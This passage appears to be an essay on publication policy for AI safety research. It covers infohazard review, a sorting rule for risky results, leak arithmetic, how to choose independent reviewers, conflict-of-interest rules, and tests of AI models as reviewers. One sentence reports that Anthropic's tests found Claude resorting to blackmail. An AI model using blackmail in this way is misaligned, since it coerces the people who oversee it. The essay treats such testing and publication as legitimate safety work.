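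Anthropic described its procedure in 2023, when a reader suggested that it should publish less. The reader's example was Hyena, a Stanford laboratory's language model design, which aimed to process much longer texts with less computation. Hyena's creators had cited Anthropic's interpretability results among the reasons for their design choices. Anthropic replied that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and sends difficult cases through a formal infohazard review. It declined to explain in detail what it regards as safe because it thought that would be irresponsible.

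Anthropic did not say who carries out this review or whether outsiders take part, so it is best treated as internal. The company does have rules for external reviewers, but they apply to risk reports about its models. Weighing each release is better than applying a blanket rule, but Anthropic sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest both in publishing, which attracts researchers, and in withholding, which keeps useful findings from competitors.

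Timaeus had a particular reason to want advice because it studies the stages a model passes through during training, and so could easily discover something like the 5% diagnostic. When it launched in October 2023, it acknowledged that its work might speed up AI and said it was seeking advice from other safety researchers and organisations. It also promised that "institutional forms" for handling the risk would be in place by the end of its current round of research. When a reader asked whether it would stop publishing by default, Timaeus answered that it had no such default, that it decided project by project, and that its current projects did not pose a significant risk.

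Timaeus has not publicly described those institutions since. It did not mention them in its February 2024 report on its papers, software, talks and finances, or in its review of 2024. It may have taken advice without publicising it. But during 2024 Timaeus went from testing its methods on language models with 3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to testing them on models with billions. If the methods are useful to developers at all, the risk it had promised to manage was growing.

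Resolution, which brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute, plans to publish openly and quickly by default, "subject to dual-use review". Dual-use research can be used for harm as well as good. Resolution's founders have not said who will do the review. They also plan to automate much of their research with AI, which could produce far more results to check. A panel that takes months over each paper would be too slow, so they will need either a quick way to pick out the risky results or much faster reviewers.

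### Review for commercial reasons

An organisation can use the same procedures to protect its business. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind told the newspaper that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

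Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could exploit and papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. An innovation that helps competitors probably also speeds up AI, so a company guarding its lead and a group worried about safety would both withhold it, and the decision alone isn't evidence of which motive was at work. A paper showing that Gemini performs poorly helps developers much less, so fear of acceleration is a weak reason to suppress it. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. It could be reasonable to delay such a paper until OpenAI had fixed the problem, but not because of acceleration. The embarrassing papers that a review process has stopped are therefore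 the best place to start when working out its real purpose.

The embargo would do little to slow AI down. If DeepMind had discovered the 5% diagnostic, a six-month wait would have kept it from competitors while Google used it to train its own models more cheaply. Withholding a result limits acceleration only if the organisation doesn't use the result either, and a company protecting its lead has no reason to hold back.

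Carlini (2025), a security researcher who left DeepMind shortly before the Financial Times report, gave a similar account under his own name in *Career Update*. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder during his seven years there, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through regardless of the rules. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientists should be able to write papers without hedging them like legal briefs. His account is one side of a dispute. He kept the details of his complaints private, and he was about to join Anthropic, a competitor. He believed that Anthropic shared his views on publishing safety work, but admitted that he had received assurances other researchers might not get.

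Google had faced similar suspicions before. In late 2020 Reuters reported that the company had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics". ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* describes how research executives told staff they were working to regain trust after the company ousted two prominent researchers and rejected their work. The executives were testing a questionnaire to assess the risks of each project, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Researchers who suspect that a review exists to protect the company's image have less reason to believe its warnings about real dangers.

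Outside critics worry about what other scientists lose when labs restrict publication. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI startup that builds tools for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would now be as willing to release something as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Her company benefits from open research, so she has an interest too.

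Some people in AI safety suspect a wider pattern, which they call safety hoarding, in which companies delay or withhold safety findings to avoid bad publicity and regulation, or to keep a selling point for themselves. Companies do have an incentive to do this. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, it drew a wave of hostile news coverage that it would have avoided by not publishing.

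The evidence that companies act on this incentive is mixed and mostly anecdotal. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that over several years it had become harder to get approval to publish, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said that the company's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, had mostly been free to publish. Even people who worry about hoarding think that most safety work that goes unpublished does so for ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper or results too small to be worth one.

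Outside reviewers could help to judge whether an organisation wants to withhold a paper because publishing it would be dangerous or because withholding it is commercially convenient, but only if they see the paper. Under Conjecture's rule, they would have seen only papers that the team had already agreed to publish.

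## Which results to send out, when, and what to show

Outside review takes time, delays work that other safety researchers could use, and tells more people about a result that may be dangerous. It is worthwhile only if some results would do real harm and someone can pick them out beforehand, and researchers disagree about both conditions.

### Whether review is worth the trouble

In Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a contributor identified only as Richard thought that publishing almost all such research was plainly good, and ranked the danger far below other concerns. Richard suspected that objectors relied more on a moral rule against helping capabilities than on any estimate of the consequences.

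Nanda also wanted researchers to publish freely, but for a different reason. He thought choosing what to study mattered more than choosing what to publish, because research that would do direct harm if published was probably not worth doing. He would still ask whether a result directly helps someone working on capabilities without teaching anyone how models work. He would not try to trace indirect effects, such as a basic finding that someone else later builds on, because that is too hard and leaves researchers paralysed. This advice is sensible for choosing projects, but it helps less when a team finds something by accident, as the team with the 5% diagnostic did while looking for signs of unwanted behaviour.

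James Payor argued in the comments that whole classes of interpretability work make it easier to improve model designs, and that researchers publish too much of it. Payor admired Anthropic's studies of how transformers process text but saw little benefit in publishing them, though he admitted that not much had happened yet in either direction. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) went further, arguing that nearly all ideas about AI should be shared only in private conversations between trusted safety researchers.

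Soares takes a milder view than either. In *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous*, he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly advance capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected researchers to come across such insights before they succeeded in making AI safe, and thought the field would have to go private before then. He would like a network of researchers from different organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He and Richard therefore disagree largely about when caution should begin.

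A simple calculation gives a reason not to withhold all safety results. Suppose ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, and all are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would grow by only 10%. If withholding results made safety researchers half as productive, safety work would fall by 50%. The calculation is weakest in assuming that results are roughly equal in value, since one exceptional result could advance capabilities by more than that 10%.

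Advances in AI seem to be very unequal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2023 language models needed 3,360 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, would have needed for the same performance. The switch to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else counted in the estimate contributed a combined factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the first two changes make up 88% of the gain. The 5% diagnostic would make up about 0.6%.

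These figures are extrapolated from small models, and neither of the two big changes came from safety research. They support Hobbhahn and Chan's middle position, that a few publishing decisions account for most of the impact, but they don't show that safety groups often face such decisions. A group should therefore expect to have few results reviewed and to like most of the answers it gets.

Even people who accept this disagree about where to look. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post saw no reason for special caution about interpretability. The commenter argued that physicists had good reason to withhold particular results that could help build a nuclear bomb, but that withholding physics in general because it might somehow help would have achieved nothing. Another commenter replied that people who studied fission hadn't been working on weapons either. The two also disagreed about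 whether good machine learning engineers would include anything by Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher at Anthropic, if asked for the ten best things to read. The first commenter would have bet at even odds that they wouldn't, and the second wanted two-to-one odds to bet that they would. A survey could settle that. Until someone runs one, a group does better to look for a specific way in which a result could help developers than to argue about whole fields.

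### A sorting rule

Most results can be published right away. Hobbhahn and Chan see very little risk in further evidence for a known finding, such as one more circuit (a group of model components that together perform some task). They also see less risk in methods that only detect something, such as probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to find out what it represents. Stephen Casper, another contributor to their post, noted that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish these techniques.

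Two kinds of result should go to review: basic insights into how networks learn, because they can change how developers design and train models, and anything that makes training faster or cheaper. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* gives a more precise list for the second kind. It presumes that five things are dangerous to disclose:

- code that trains networks faster
- a new technique that does so
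- a specific new theory that leads to such techniques
- the fact that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster
- the fact that it is interested in doing so

The last two are easy to overlook. The technique is already public, but when a capable group adopts it, others learn which of many published ideas is worth trying. The list also covers only training, so it leaves out methods that make a finished model better at planning or using tools. A group that copies the list should add them.

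A group should sort results by possible use, not by type of research. The 5% diagnostic, for example, is a detection method, which would normally count as low risk, but it is also a way to make training cheaper. Any result that offers a specific way to make a model cheaper or more capable should go to review, however its authors classify it.

Small experiments can mislead whoever decides which results to send out. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A result whose advantage grows with the size of the model or the difficulty of the target should go to review even if the advantage is slight in small experiments.

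A beginner's first project rarely needs review. Hobbhahn and Chan think a beginner working without a mentor is very unlikely to produce anything harmful, and Nanda has seen such beginners become very stressed about the possibility. A beginner who still sees a specific danger can ask one experienced researcher.

Someone other than the authors should choose which results to send out, or the bias that review is meant to correct will affect what gets reviewed. Wasil and colleagues give this job to the review board they propose for AI companies. In their example, five volunteers from the company's safety teams read each abstract, skim the relevant parts of the paper and clear most papers at that point. They read the rest in full and recommend publication, partial publication or no publication. The board brings in outsiders only when it sees a need, and each company decides whether the board's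 recommendations are binding.

Wasil and colleagues expected a board to examine only 3 to 10 decisions a year in full, including decisions about sharing models. They based this estimate on output in 2022, when OpenAI listed 18 publications. They also suggested a limit of about two weeks for each review. If five people spent a day on each case, the full reviews would take 15 to 50 person-days a year. That is little for a large company but a lot for a group of six, which might send out only one or two results. The estimate is out of date for any group that uses AI to produce papers in bulk. Such a group would have to be more selective about which papers it sends out, and could check its choices by occasionally sending reviewers a paper it had already cleared.

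### When to ask

A group should ask briefly when a project starts and again before its first talk, shared draft or public code release. Any of these can give away the result.

The early check can be short. At Conjecture, the project leader and the person responsible for secrecy meet at the start to note what the project covers, what people have already written about it, who knows about it and who needs to know, and then set its level of secrecy. Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to approach the board during planning, particularly before a large training run, because restricting a finished paper is harder and costs more.

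The main reason to ask reviewers early is that a finished paper is harder to hold back. By then, a student may need it to graduate, the group may have promised it to a funder, and a dozen colleagues may have read a draft. Reviewers feel this pressure too, because suggesting a different experiment is much easier than telling someone to shelve a year's work. The experiment with law students described earlier found no sign that bias grows with time, so it doesn't give a further reason to ask early.

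Early advice can also change the project. Casper thought that work too risky to publish is often better left undone, but a reviewer may find a less drastic option. The team with the diagnostic could have looked for a signal that appears only in finished models, which might still have revealed unwanted behaviour without helping developers decide when to stop training.

Engineers have a similar reason to consider safety early. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. That estimate is about building systems, so it applies to research only by analogy, and research is less predictable than engineering because nobody knows at the start what a project will find. An early reviewer can prepare for surprises only by naming the findings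 that should bring the team back for another review, such as any drop in the cost of training.

### The review file

All reviewers need the same written file of facts and questions. The table lists what it should include, with sample entries for the diagnostic.

| Item | What the authors write | Sample entry for the 5% diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Result | What they found, on which models, and how sure they are | A number computed during training shows when a model has finished learning a skill; it worked on three small models |
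| Effect on capabilities | Any measured change in performance or cost, and how it varies with model size | 5% less compute at all three sizes; untested on large models |
| Use for safety | Who would use it, for what, and what they use now | Teams that look for misleading behaviour could find it during training instead of afterwards |
| Case against release | Who could use it to advance capabilities, how, and by how much | A large developer adds it to its training software and saves 5% on every run |
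| Nearest public work | What others already know, and what this adds | A published method tracks similar signals, but only in one type of model |
| Release options | Every realistic option, in no order of preference | Nothing; the safety findings alone; a paper without code; everything |
| Interests and readers | What the authors gain, any deadline, and who has seen the result | One student needs the paper to graduate; six colleagues have read a draft |
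| Questions | The same for every reviewer, to answer for each release option | How much would this speed up capabilities, and how much safety? |

Authors should measure a result's effect on capabilities where they can. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing a safety method both on the problem it is meant to solve and on ordinary tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs. A method that improves safety only by making the model more capable in general has not improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

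Of the items in the file, authors are most likely to do the case against release badly. In their checklist, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks" (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential). In one of their filled-in examples, about a mathematical proof that AI systems tend to seek power, the answer is just "N/A". In another, about a set of text games for testing whether AI systems behave morally, the researchers acknowledge that they modified a popular software library so that a language model would produce text faster. They left the box for efficiency gains unticked on the grounds that other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They may well be right, but an outside reviewer should make that judgment, so the file should state the speed-up, list the other tools, and leave the conclusion open.

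Two prompts in Wasil and colleagues' questionnaire make evasion harder. One tells a team to suppose that the release led to a catastrophe and to explain what happened. The other asks whether the result would change the team's thinking, help it build more powerful AI or put pressure on it to move faster if a rival had published the result and the team did not have it. A team that would hurry to copy the diagnostic from a rival can hardly claim that nobody else will want it. A group that wants to withhold a result should have to meet the same standard as one that wants to publish. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, asks for similar detail from anyone who wants to withhold something: who could misuse it, how, on what scale, how plausible that is and whether redaction would help. If any of these details is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction.

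The file should not reveal which option the authors prefer. Wasil and colleagues end their questionnaire by asking what the authors propose to release, to whom, when, how and why. That suits a board that has to approve a plan. But an outside reviewer who knows what the authors hope to hear may agree out of politeness, or object in order to look independent. The authors can write down their preference, date it and keep it out of the file until the reviews are in. They should also watch for subtler hints, such as three pages on the benefits and two lines on the harm.

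Filling in a form doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI systems that carry out cyberattacks. In 57% of them, the authors acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% reported any countermeasure beyond general advice on defence. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that checklists reduce deaths in surgery, but they warn that a questionnaire can become a formality and give a false sense of safety. A review file requires more judgment than a surgical checklist, which mostly confirms definite steps, so the file's value depends on whether a reviewer challenges the answers.

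### How many people can know

Every reviewer is another person who could leak the result. If n people each independently keep a secret with probability p, they all keep it with probability pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for a company of 30, and the table adds smaller groups.

| People who know | If each is 99% reliable | If each is 95% reliable | If each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
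| 8 | 92% | 66% | 43% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

If each person is 95% likely to keep a secret, three people will probably keep it, but thirty probably won't. Wasil and colleagues find that even when each employee is 99.5% reliable, there is a 92% chance of a leak if 500 of them know. For 100 employees, they give the chance of a leak as 60%, but that is the chance that the secret holds. The chance of a leak is 39%.

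The authors know the result too, so the right comparison is between the team alone and the team with its reviewers. Five authors who are each 95% reliable have a 77% chance of keeping a secret. Adding three equally reliable reviewers lowers this to 66%. This drop of 11 percentage points is a real drawback of review, but only for results that the group ends up withholding.

Whether review is worth the added risk of leaks depends on how many mistakes the reviewers prevent. Suppose a result is dangerous, the team alone would wrongly publish it 30% of the time, and three reviewers cut this to 10%. Counting both wrong decisions and leaks, the result gets out 46% of the time without review and 40% with it. If everyone is 99% reliable, the figures are 33% and 17%, and review is clearly worthwhile. With ten reviewers who are 95% reliable and no better at preventing mistakes than three, the result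 gets out 58% of the time, which is worse than with no review.

None of these probabilities comes from data on actual leaks, and colleagues' lapses aren't independent, since one careless habit can affect a whole office. Conjecture notes that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years, which favours outside review of results that a group plans to release soon, for example once someone else has published them.

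Some precautions take almost no effort. Conjecture keeps a list of who knows each secret, and it advises sharing documents with named people instead of through an open link. It also advises sharing them in a form that hides earlier versions, because deleted text can survive in the editing history. It prefers to pass on secrets in conversation. A review file has to be in writing, but the authors can keep it short and explain the sensitive details on a call.

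### What to leave out

Reviewers can often judge a result without being able to reproduce it. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial plans and side effects but not how to manufacture the drug. He proposes that safety researchers likewise publish their evidence but leave out the prompts, trained models or attack details that would help someone misuse the work, or show them only to vetted outsiders.

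Reviewers of the diagnostic need to know what it measures, how much compute it saves, on which models, and how much work it would take a developer to adopt it. They do not need the code or the formula, or to know exactly which parts of the model the team monitored. For example, the team can say that a competent engineer could add the method to existing training software in a week, which is enough for a reviewer to judge how quickly it would spread.

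A reviewer whose redacted file shows only the effect can't tell whether the method is obvious, and so can't estimate how soon someone else would find it. The team could show the method to one reviewer and the redacted file to the others, or start with the redacted file and reveal more when a reviewer explains why the extra detail matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) addresses a similar problem for companies that let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities. It sets out three levels of disclosure. For training data, the minimal level is a list of excluded topics, the substantial level is the share of the data that could be misused, and the comprehensive level is controlled searches of the data itself.

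Redaction fails when the idea is the valuable part. A skilled engineer who hears that a model's internal activity shows when to stop training may be able to work out the method. The team can test for this by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the method to reconstruct it from the redacted file in a day. If the colleague succeeds, the redactions protect very little, and the team should show the file to fewer people.

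## Choosing the reviewers

Once the review file is ready, the group has to decide who should read it. It usually thinks first of people it already knows, because they understand the work and answer quickly. But people who work together tend to make the same mistakes, and asking more of them doesn't help catch a mistake they all share.

### Why independence matters more than headcount

Suppose k people each estimate how many days sooner AI systems would reach a given level of ability because of a release, and the group averages their answers. The expected squared error of that average is

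b² + σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/k]

The shared bias, b, is the amount by which the whole panel tends to err in one direction. The standard deviation, σ, is the typical size of each person's individual error. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the individual errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Averaging does not reduce b² or σ²ρ, the part of the individual errors that panel members have in common. Only the rest, σ²(1−ρ), shrinks as the panel grows. The square root of the sum is the panel's typical error in days.

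The table applies the formula to five panels. The inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them for publication decisions. A negative bias means the panel underestimates the acceleration.

| Panel | b (days) | σ (days) | ρ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 insiders | −10 | 8 | 0.6 | 12.0 days |
| 20 insiders | −10 | 8 | 0.6 | 11.8 days |
| 3 outsiders | −2 | 12 | 0.2 | 8.4 days |
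| 3 outsiders who think alike | −2 | 12 | 0.6 | 10.5 days |
| 3 outsiders with most of the insiders' bias | −8 | 12 | 0.2 | 11.5 days |

For the five insiders the sum is 100 + 64 × 0.68, or about 143.5, and its square root is 12.0. Asking fifteen more insiders improves the answer by less than a fifth of a day. Three outsiders give a much better answer, even though each is less precise than an insider, but they lose nearly all of that advantage if they share most of the insiders' bias. They could easily share it if they trained under the same supervisors or have spent years reading the same forum. A reviewer's employer is therefore a poor guide to how independent they are.

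Adding reviewers reduces the error when they are independent. One outsider with the figures in the third row would typically miss by 12.2 days, slightly more than the five insiders would. Two would miss by 9.5 days and ten by 6.7. Each extra reviewer could also leak the result, so three or four is a sensible number for most cases.

Agreement within a panel is a misleading sign of accuracy. The insiders' answers would typically differ from their average by about 5 days, and the outsiders' from theirs by about 11, so the insiders would look more reliable even though they would be further from the truth.

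### Expertise and closeness

An independent reviewer needs some understanding of the result, but the people who understand it best often work on something similar. The economist Danielle Li studied this conflict between expertise and independence at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists evaluate applications for research grants. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft (Li, 2013) reported that the bias was in favour of those projects.

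Li used the committees' mix of permanent and temporary members to separate favouritism from quality. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* compares applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. These applicants were of statistically similar quality, so a difference in how committees treated them is unlikely to reflect better science.

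At the NIH, reviewers' expertise improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias worsened them. Li warned that seeking impartial reviewers could therefore make those decisions worse. In the formula, a reviewer close to the work has a smaller σ but a larger b.

The conflict should be milder in a review of publication risk. NIH reviewers judged the science itself, which people in the same area know best. A reviewer of the 5% diagnostic mainly has to judge what developers would do with it, and another interpretability researcher may know no more about that than the team does. The group should look for experts on the consequences, who often don't work closely with the method.

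Even experienced researchers disagree a great deal when they judge work of this kind. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Pairs of researchers then discussed their scores and revised them. When a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, people who had not taken part in that discussion agreed 68% of the time. For less confident researchers, agreement stayed around chance with or without discussion.

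Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to sort the causes of disagreement. The most common, at 23%, was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies keep researchers to their narrower areas of expertise. A group choosing reviewers can follow the same advice by deciding which question each person should answer and asking how confident they are.

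Reviewers who favour their own area can also affect work before anyone submits it. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that scientists who expect bias may put less effort into their research and their applications. A safety team that expects a hostile panel could likewise write a thin review file or decide that its result doesn't need review. So the researchers under review need to see the panel as fair, even if they don't choose its members.

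### A mixed panel

For a result like the diagnostic, a good panel has three members with different knowledge and different interests.

One reviewer should be someone who trains large models. This person can say whether developers already use an equivalent of the method, how much work it would take to add it to an existing system, and whether a 5% saving on a small model is likely to persist on a large one. A current employee of a developer often doesn't meet the definition of an outside reviewer, because the employer would save money if the result were published. People who recently left a developer, or who run large training jobs at a university or public laboratory, are better candidates. The group should still ask whether they own shares in an AI company, since former employees often do.

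Another should be a safety researcher who favours a rival approach. If the team studies the inside of models, this reviewer might prefer to monitor what models do and restrict what they can reach. They would know enough to judge whether safety researchers need the diagnostic, and would have no reason to want interpretability to look important. They may well undervalue the diagnostic, but that is useful if the other reviewers tend to overvalue it, because b in the formula is the bias of the whole panel, and it falls when members' biases point in opposite directions.

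The remaining member should have no stake in the prestige of AI research. Everyone in the field, including people who think its discoveries are dangerous, gains a little from the belief that those discoveries matter. An economist who studies how companies adopt new techniques, or a historian of technology, doesn't share that interest. They will need more explanation and may miss technical points, but they are likely to ask how quickly industry took up comparable methods in the past.

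The release of *TASTE* shows where such a panel would help. On a safety forum, a commenter objected that the test could become a target for improving AI models' general research judgment, which would speed up capabilities. One of the test's creators replied that it was uncertain whether training a model to do well on one such test would carry over to others. The creator admitted that capabilities researchers could also use the team's method for collecting better human judgments, but expected safety researchers to use it much more and thought others might discover it anyway. The team published the method openly but shares the test only with safety researchers who ask for it.

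That may be the right decision, and the reply is candid about the risks. But it leaves open whether AI developers already knew that discussion and confidence ratings produce better data, a factual question the creators were badly placed to answer. Someone who collects such data at an AI developer could probably have answered it in an afternoon.

The group shouldn't keep asking the same three people. Reviewers who see every result gradually become colleagues, and if several groups rely on the same few reviewers, one person's blind spot affects every group. A closed circle also discourages newcomers. In an article by the American Economic Association, Li gives the example of a science student from a minority or a rural institution who decides not to enter a field because it looks "clubby". The group could replace one reviewer each year and include people from outside its usual network.

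### Friends, funders, collaborators and competitors

Friends want to spare the team disappointment, so they are likely to look for reasons why the result is harmless, or to surround a warning with so much praise that the team misses it. If they know the team would prefer secrecy, they are likely to look for reasons why publishing would be harmful instead. This can happen without any dishonesty. In the auditing experiment described earlier, an imaginary client was enough to shift professional judgments.

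In a small field, excluding everyone the team knows would leave few qualified reviewers. The group could instead exclude anyone a team member would feel uncomfortable disappointing, and ask the remaining candidates to disclose how they know the team.

Funders have interests of their own that can bias their advice. A funder that paid for the project may want a visible success to show its donors, while one worried about its reputation may prefer that nothing controversial appear. Either way, the team will treat the funder's opinion as an instruction, because next year's budget depends on the relationship. A reviewer who hopes for a grant from the group, or a job in it, is just as much of a problem, because they have a reason to give the answer its leaders want.

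Collaborators have often helped form the ideas behind the result, so they share the team's assumptions as well as its interests. They may also gain citations when the result is published. They can help check whether the review file is accurate, because that doesn't require independence, but the group shouldn't count their estimates as outside opinions.

Competitors have the most complicated incentives. A rival safety team working on the same problem might exaggerate the danger to gain time for its own paper. A company that trains models gains most if it reads the method, advises secrecy and then uses the method itself. A rival might also dismiss the result as trivial out of pride, which would make it look safe to publish. The recommended rival for the panel is therefore someone who takes a different approach to safety and isn't racing for the same result.

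One biased warning can also influence the rest of the panel. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and then saw scores that they believed to be other evaluators'. Critical scores lowered their own scores more than favourable scores raised them. How close the other evaluators' fields were to their own had no measurable effect. If reviewers of a possible release react the same way, a competitor's warning would easily influence the others, even those from other fields. This is a reason to collect each reviewer's answer before they see anyone else's.

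### Rules on conflicts of interest

Few organisations have published conflict-of-interest rules for this kind of review, but two have written them for related tasks. Apollo Research's norms cover its paid testing of other organisations' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risk, sets out how the company will choose outside reviewers. Those reviewers comment on Anthropic's reports on its models' risks and have no role in deciding whether it publishes research papers.

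| | Apollo Research, as a tester | Anthropic, choosing reviewers of risk reports |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Generally a fair market rate, never dependent on the outcome | No set fee; reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies |
| Financial interests | Individuals with an interest step aside; Apollo takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests | None allowed for the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review or the managers above them |
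| Personal ties | No stated rule | No family, romantic or shared-household ties to anyone at Anthropic, for reviewers or the managers above them |
| Who approves the choice | No stated rule | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board |
| Time for a review | No stated rule | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days |

Apollo Research tries to keep payment from influencing its findings by separating the fee from the result. But a tester who earned all their income from AI companies could follow that rule perfectly and still worry about losing the next contract. Anthropic's policy addresses this worry directly. It calls for reviewers with reasons to be candid and gives depending "entirely" on AI companies as an example of what to avoid. That wording doesn't cover a reviewer who gets 80% of their income from such companies, though they would have much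 the same worry.

Anthropic's ban includes managers, and a research group should copy this, because a reviewer who owns no shares may still work for someone with a lot to lose. The personal rule lists only family, romantic partners and people who share a home, so a former supervisor or a close friend would be allowed.

The approval rule matters most for a group that wants to avoid choosing its own reviewers. Anthropic gave its trust the power to approve reviewers in April 2026, and the trust can also request a review itself. A six-person research group has no such trust, but the authors could propose six reviewers and let a board member or a researcher at another organisation choose three. The authors could object to a choice if they gave their reasons in writing.

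Another strength of Anthropic's rules is that reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require, although Anthropic may divide the sections among several people. Reviewers may publish anything about the report except confidential information, and they may criticize how the company treated them. Reviewers of a secret research result would have to have less freedom to publish, but a group could still let them say publicly that it had consulted them and whether it had followed their advice.

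All this is largely untested. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment and notes that no established organisations do it. Anthropic has to obtain a review only if its trust requests one, or if a report covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need. The chief executive and a senior official make the final decision on most reports. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version of the policy still relied largely on self-reporting.

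Neither set of rules covers intellectual interests. A researcher who has argued for ten years that interpretability is harmless has a reputation to defend, even with no shares to declare. Reviewers can use a short form to disclose their financial interests, what they have said publicly about releasing such work, and which answer would embarrass them.

### Pay, credit and private use

A group should agree a fixed fee with reviewers before they read the file and pay it whatever they conclude. Unpaid reviewers are easier to recruit from among friends, who do it as a favour, but friendship is a poor basis for choosing a panel. The fee should also cover enough time for a careful review. The researchers in *TASTE* received professional rates but had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. A reviewer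 who has to work out what a developer would do with a method probably needs a day.

Thanking reviewers in the paper creates a subtler conflict of interest, because they get that credit only if the paper is published. Offering them co-authorship would be much worse. It would be fairer to publish a yearly list of everyone who reviewed for the group, without saying which results they saw. Reviewers would then get the same credit whether they advised for or against release, and readers could check the list for conflicts of interest.

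The reviewer best able to judge the diagnostic may also be best able to profit from it. On a training run that cost $100 million, a 5% saving would be worth $5 million. A confidentiality agreement stops reviewers from disclosing the method, but it doesn't necessarily stop them from using it. The group should also have reviewers promise not to use the result, or advise anyone else to use it, until it is public.

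Such a promise is hard to enforce, because nobody can prove where an engineer got an idea, and a reviewer who trains models can't unlearn what they read. Reviewers are most likely to keep the promise when they would gain little by breaking it, which is another reason to prefer people who no longer work for a developer. If only a current employee has the necessary knowledge, the group can ask narrow questions that don't reveal the method. A question like "How much would your team change to save 5% of its compute?" might be enough. The promise should also cover investments, since someone who learns of a large saving before it becomes public could trade on it.

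### AI models as reviewers

A group with many results might want to use an AI model as a reviewer, because a model has no career to protect and can answer in minutes. The evidence on whether models judge such questions well is discouraging, though it comes from related tasks.

Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* mainly to answer a question of this kind. They selected 92 pairs of safety proposals in which one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale and was strongly confident after discussion. They then asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, matching the researcher's preference 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Other human researchers were estimated to match it 77% of the time.

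The models made some crude errors. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was 69% accurate on pairs that answered different questions.

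The comparison with humans was also unfair. Readers of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. One of the creators conceded that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Without discussion, researchers' judgments agreed only 53% of the time, so a single model may not be much worse than a single researcher working alone. The low agreement suggests that neither is very reliable, which is another reason to consult several people.

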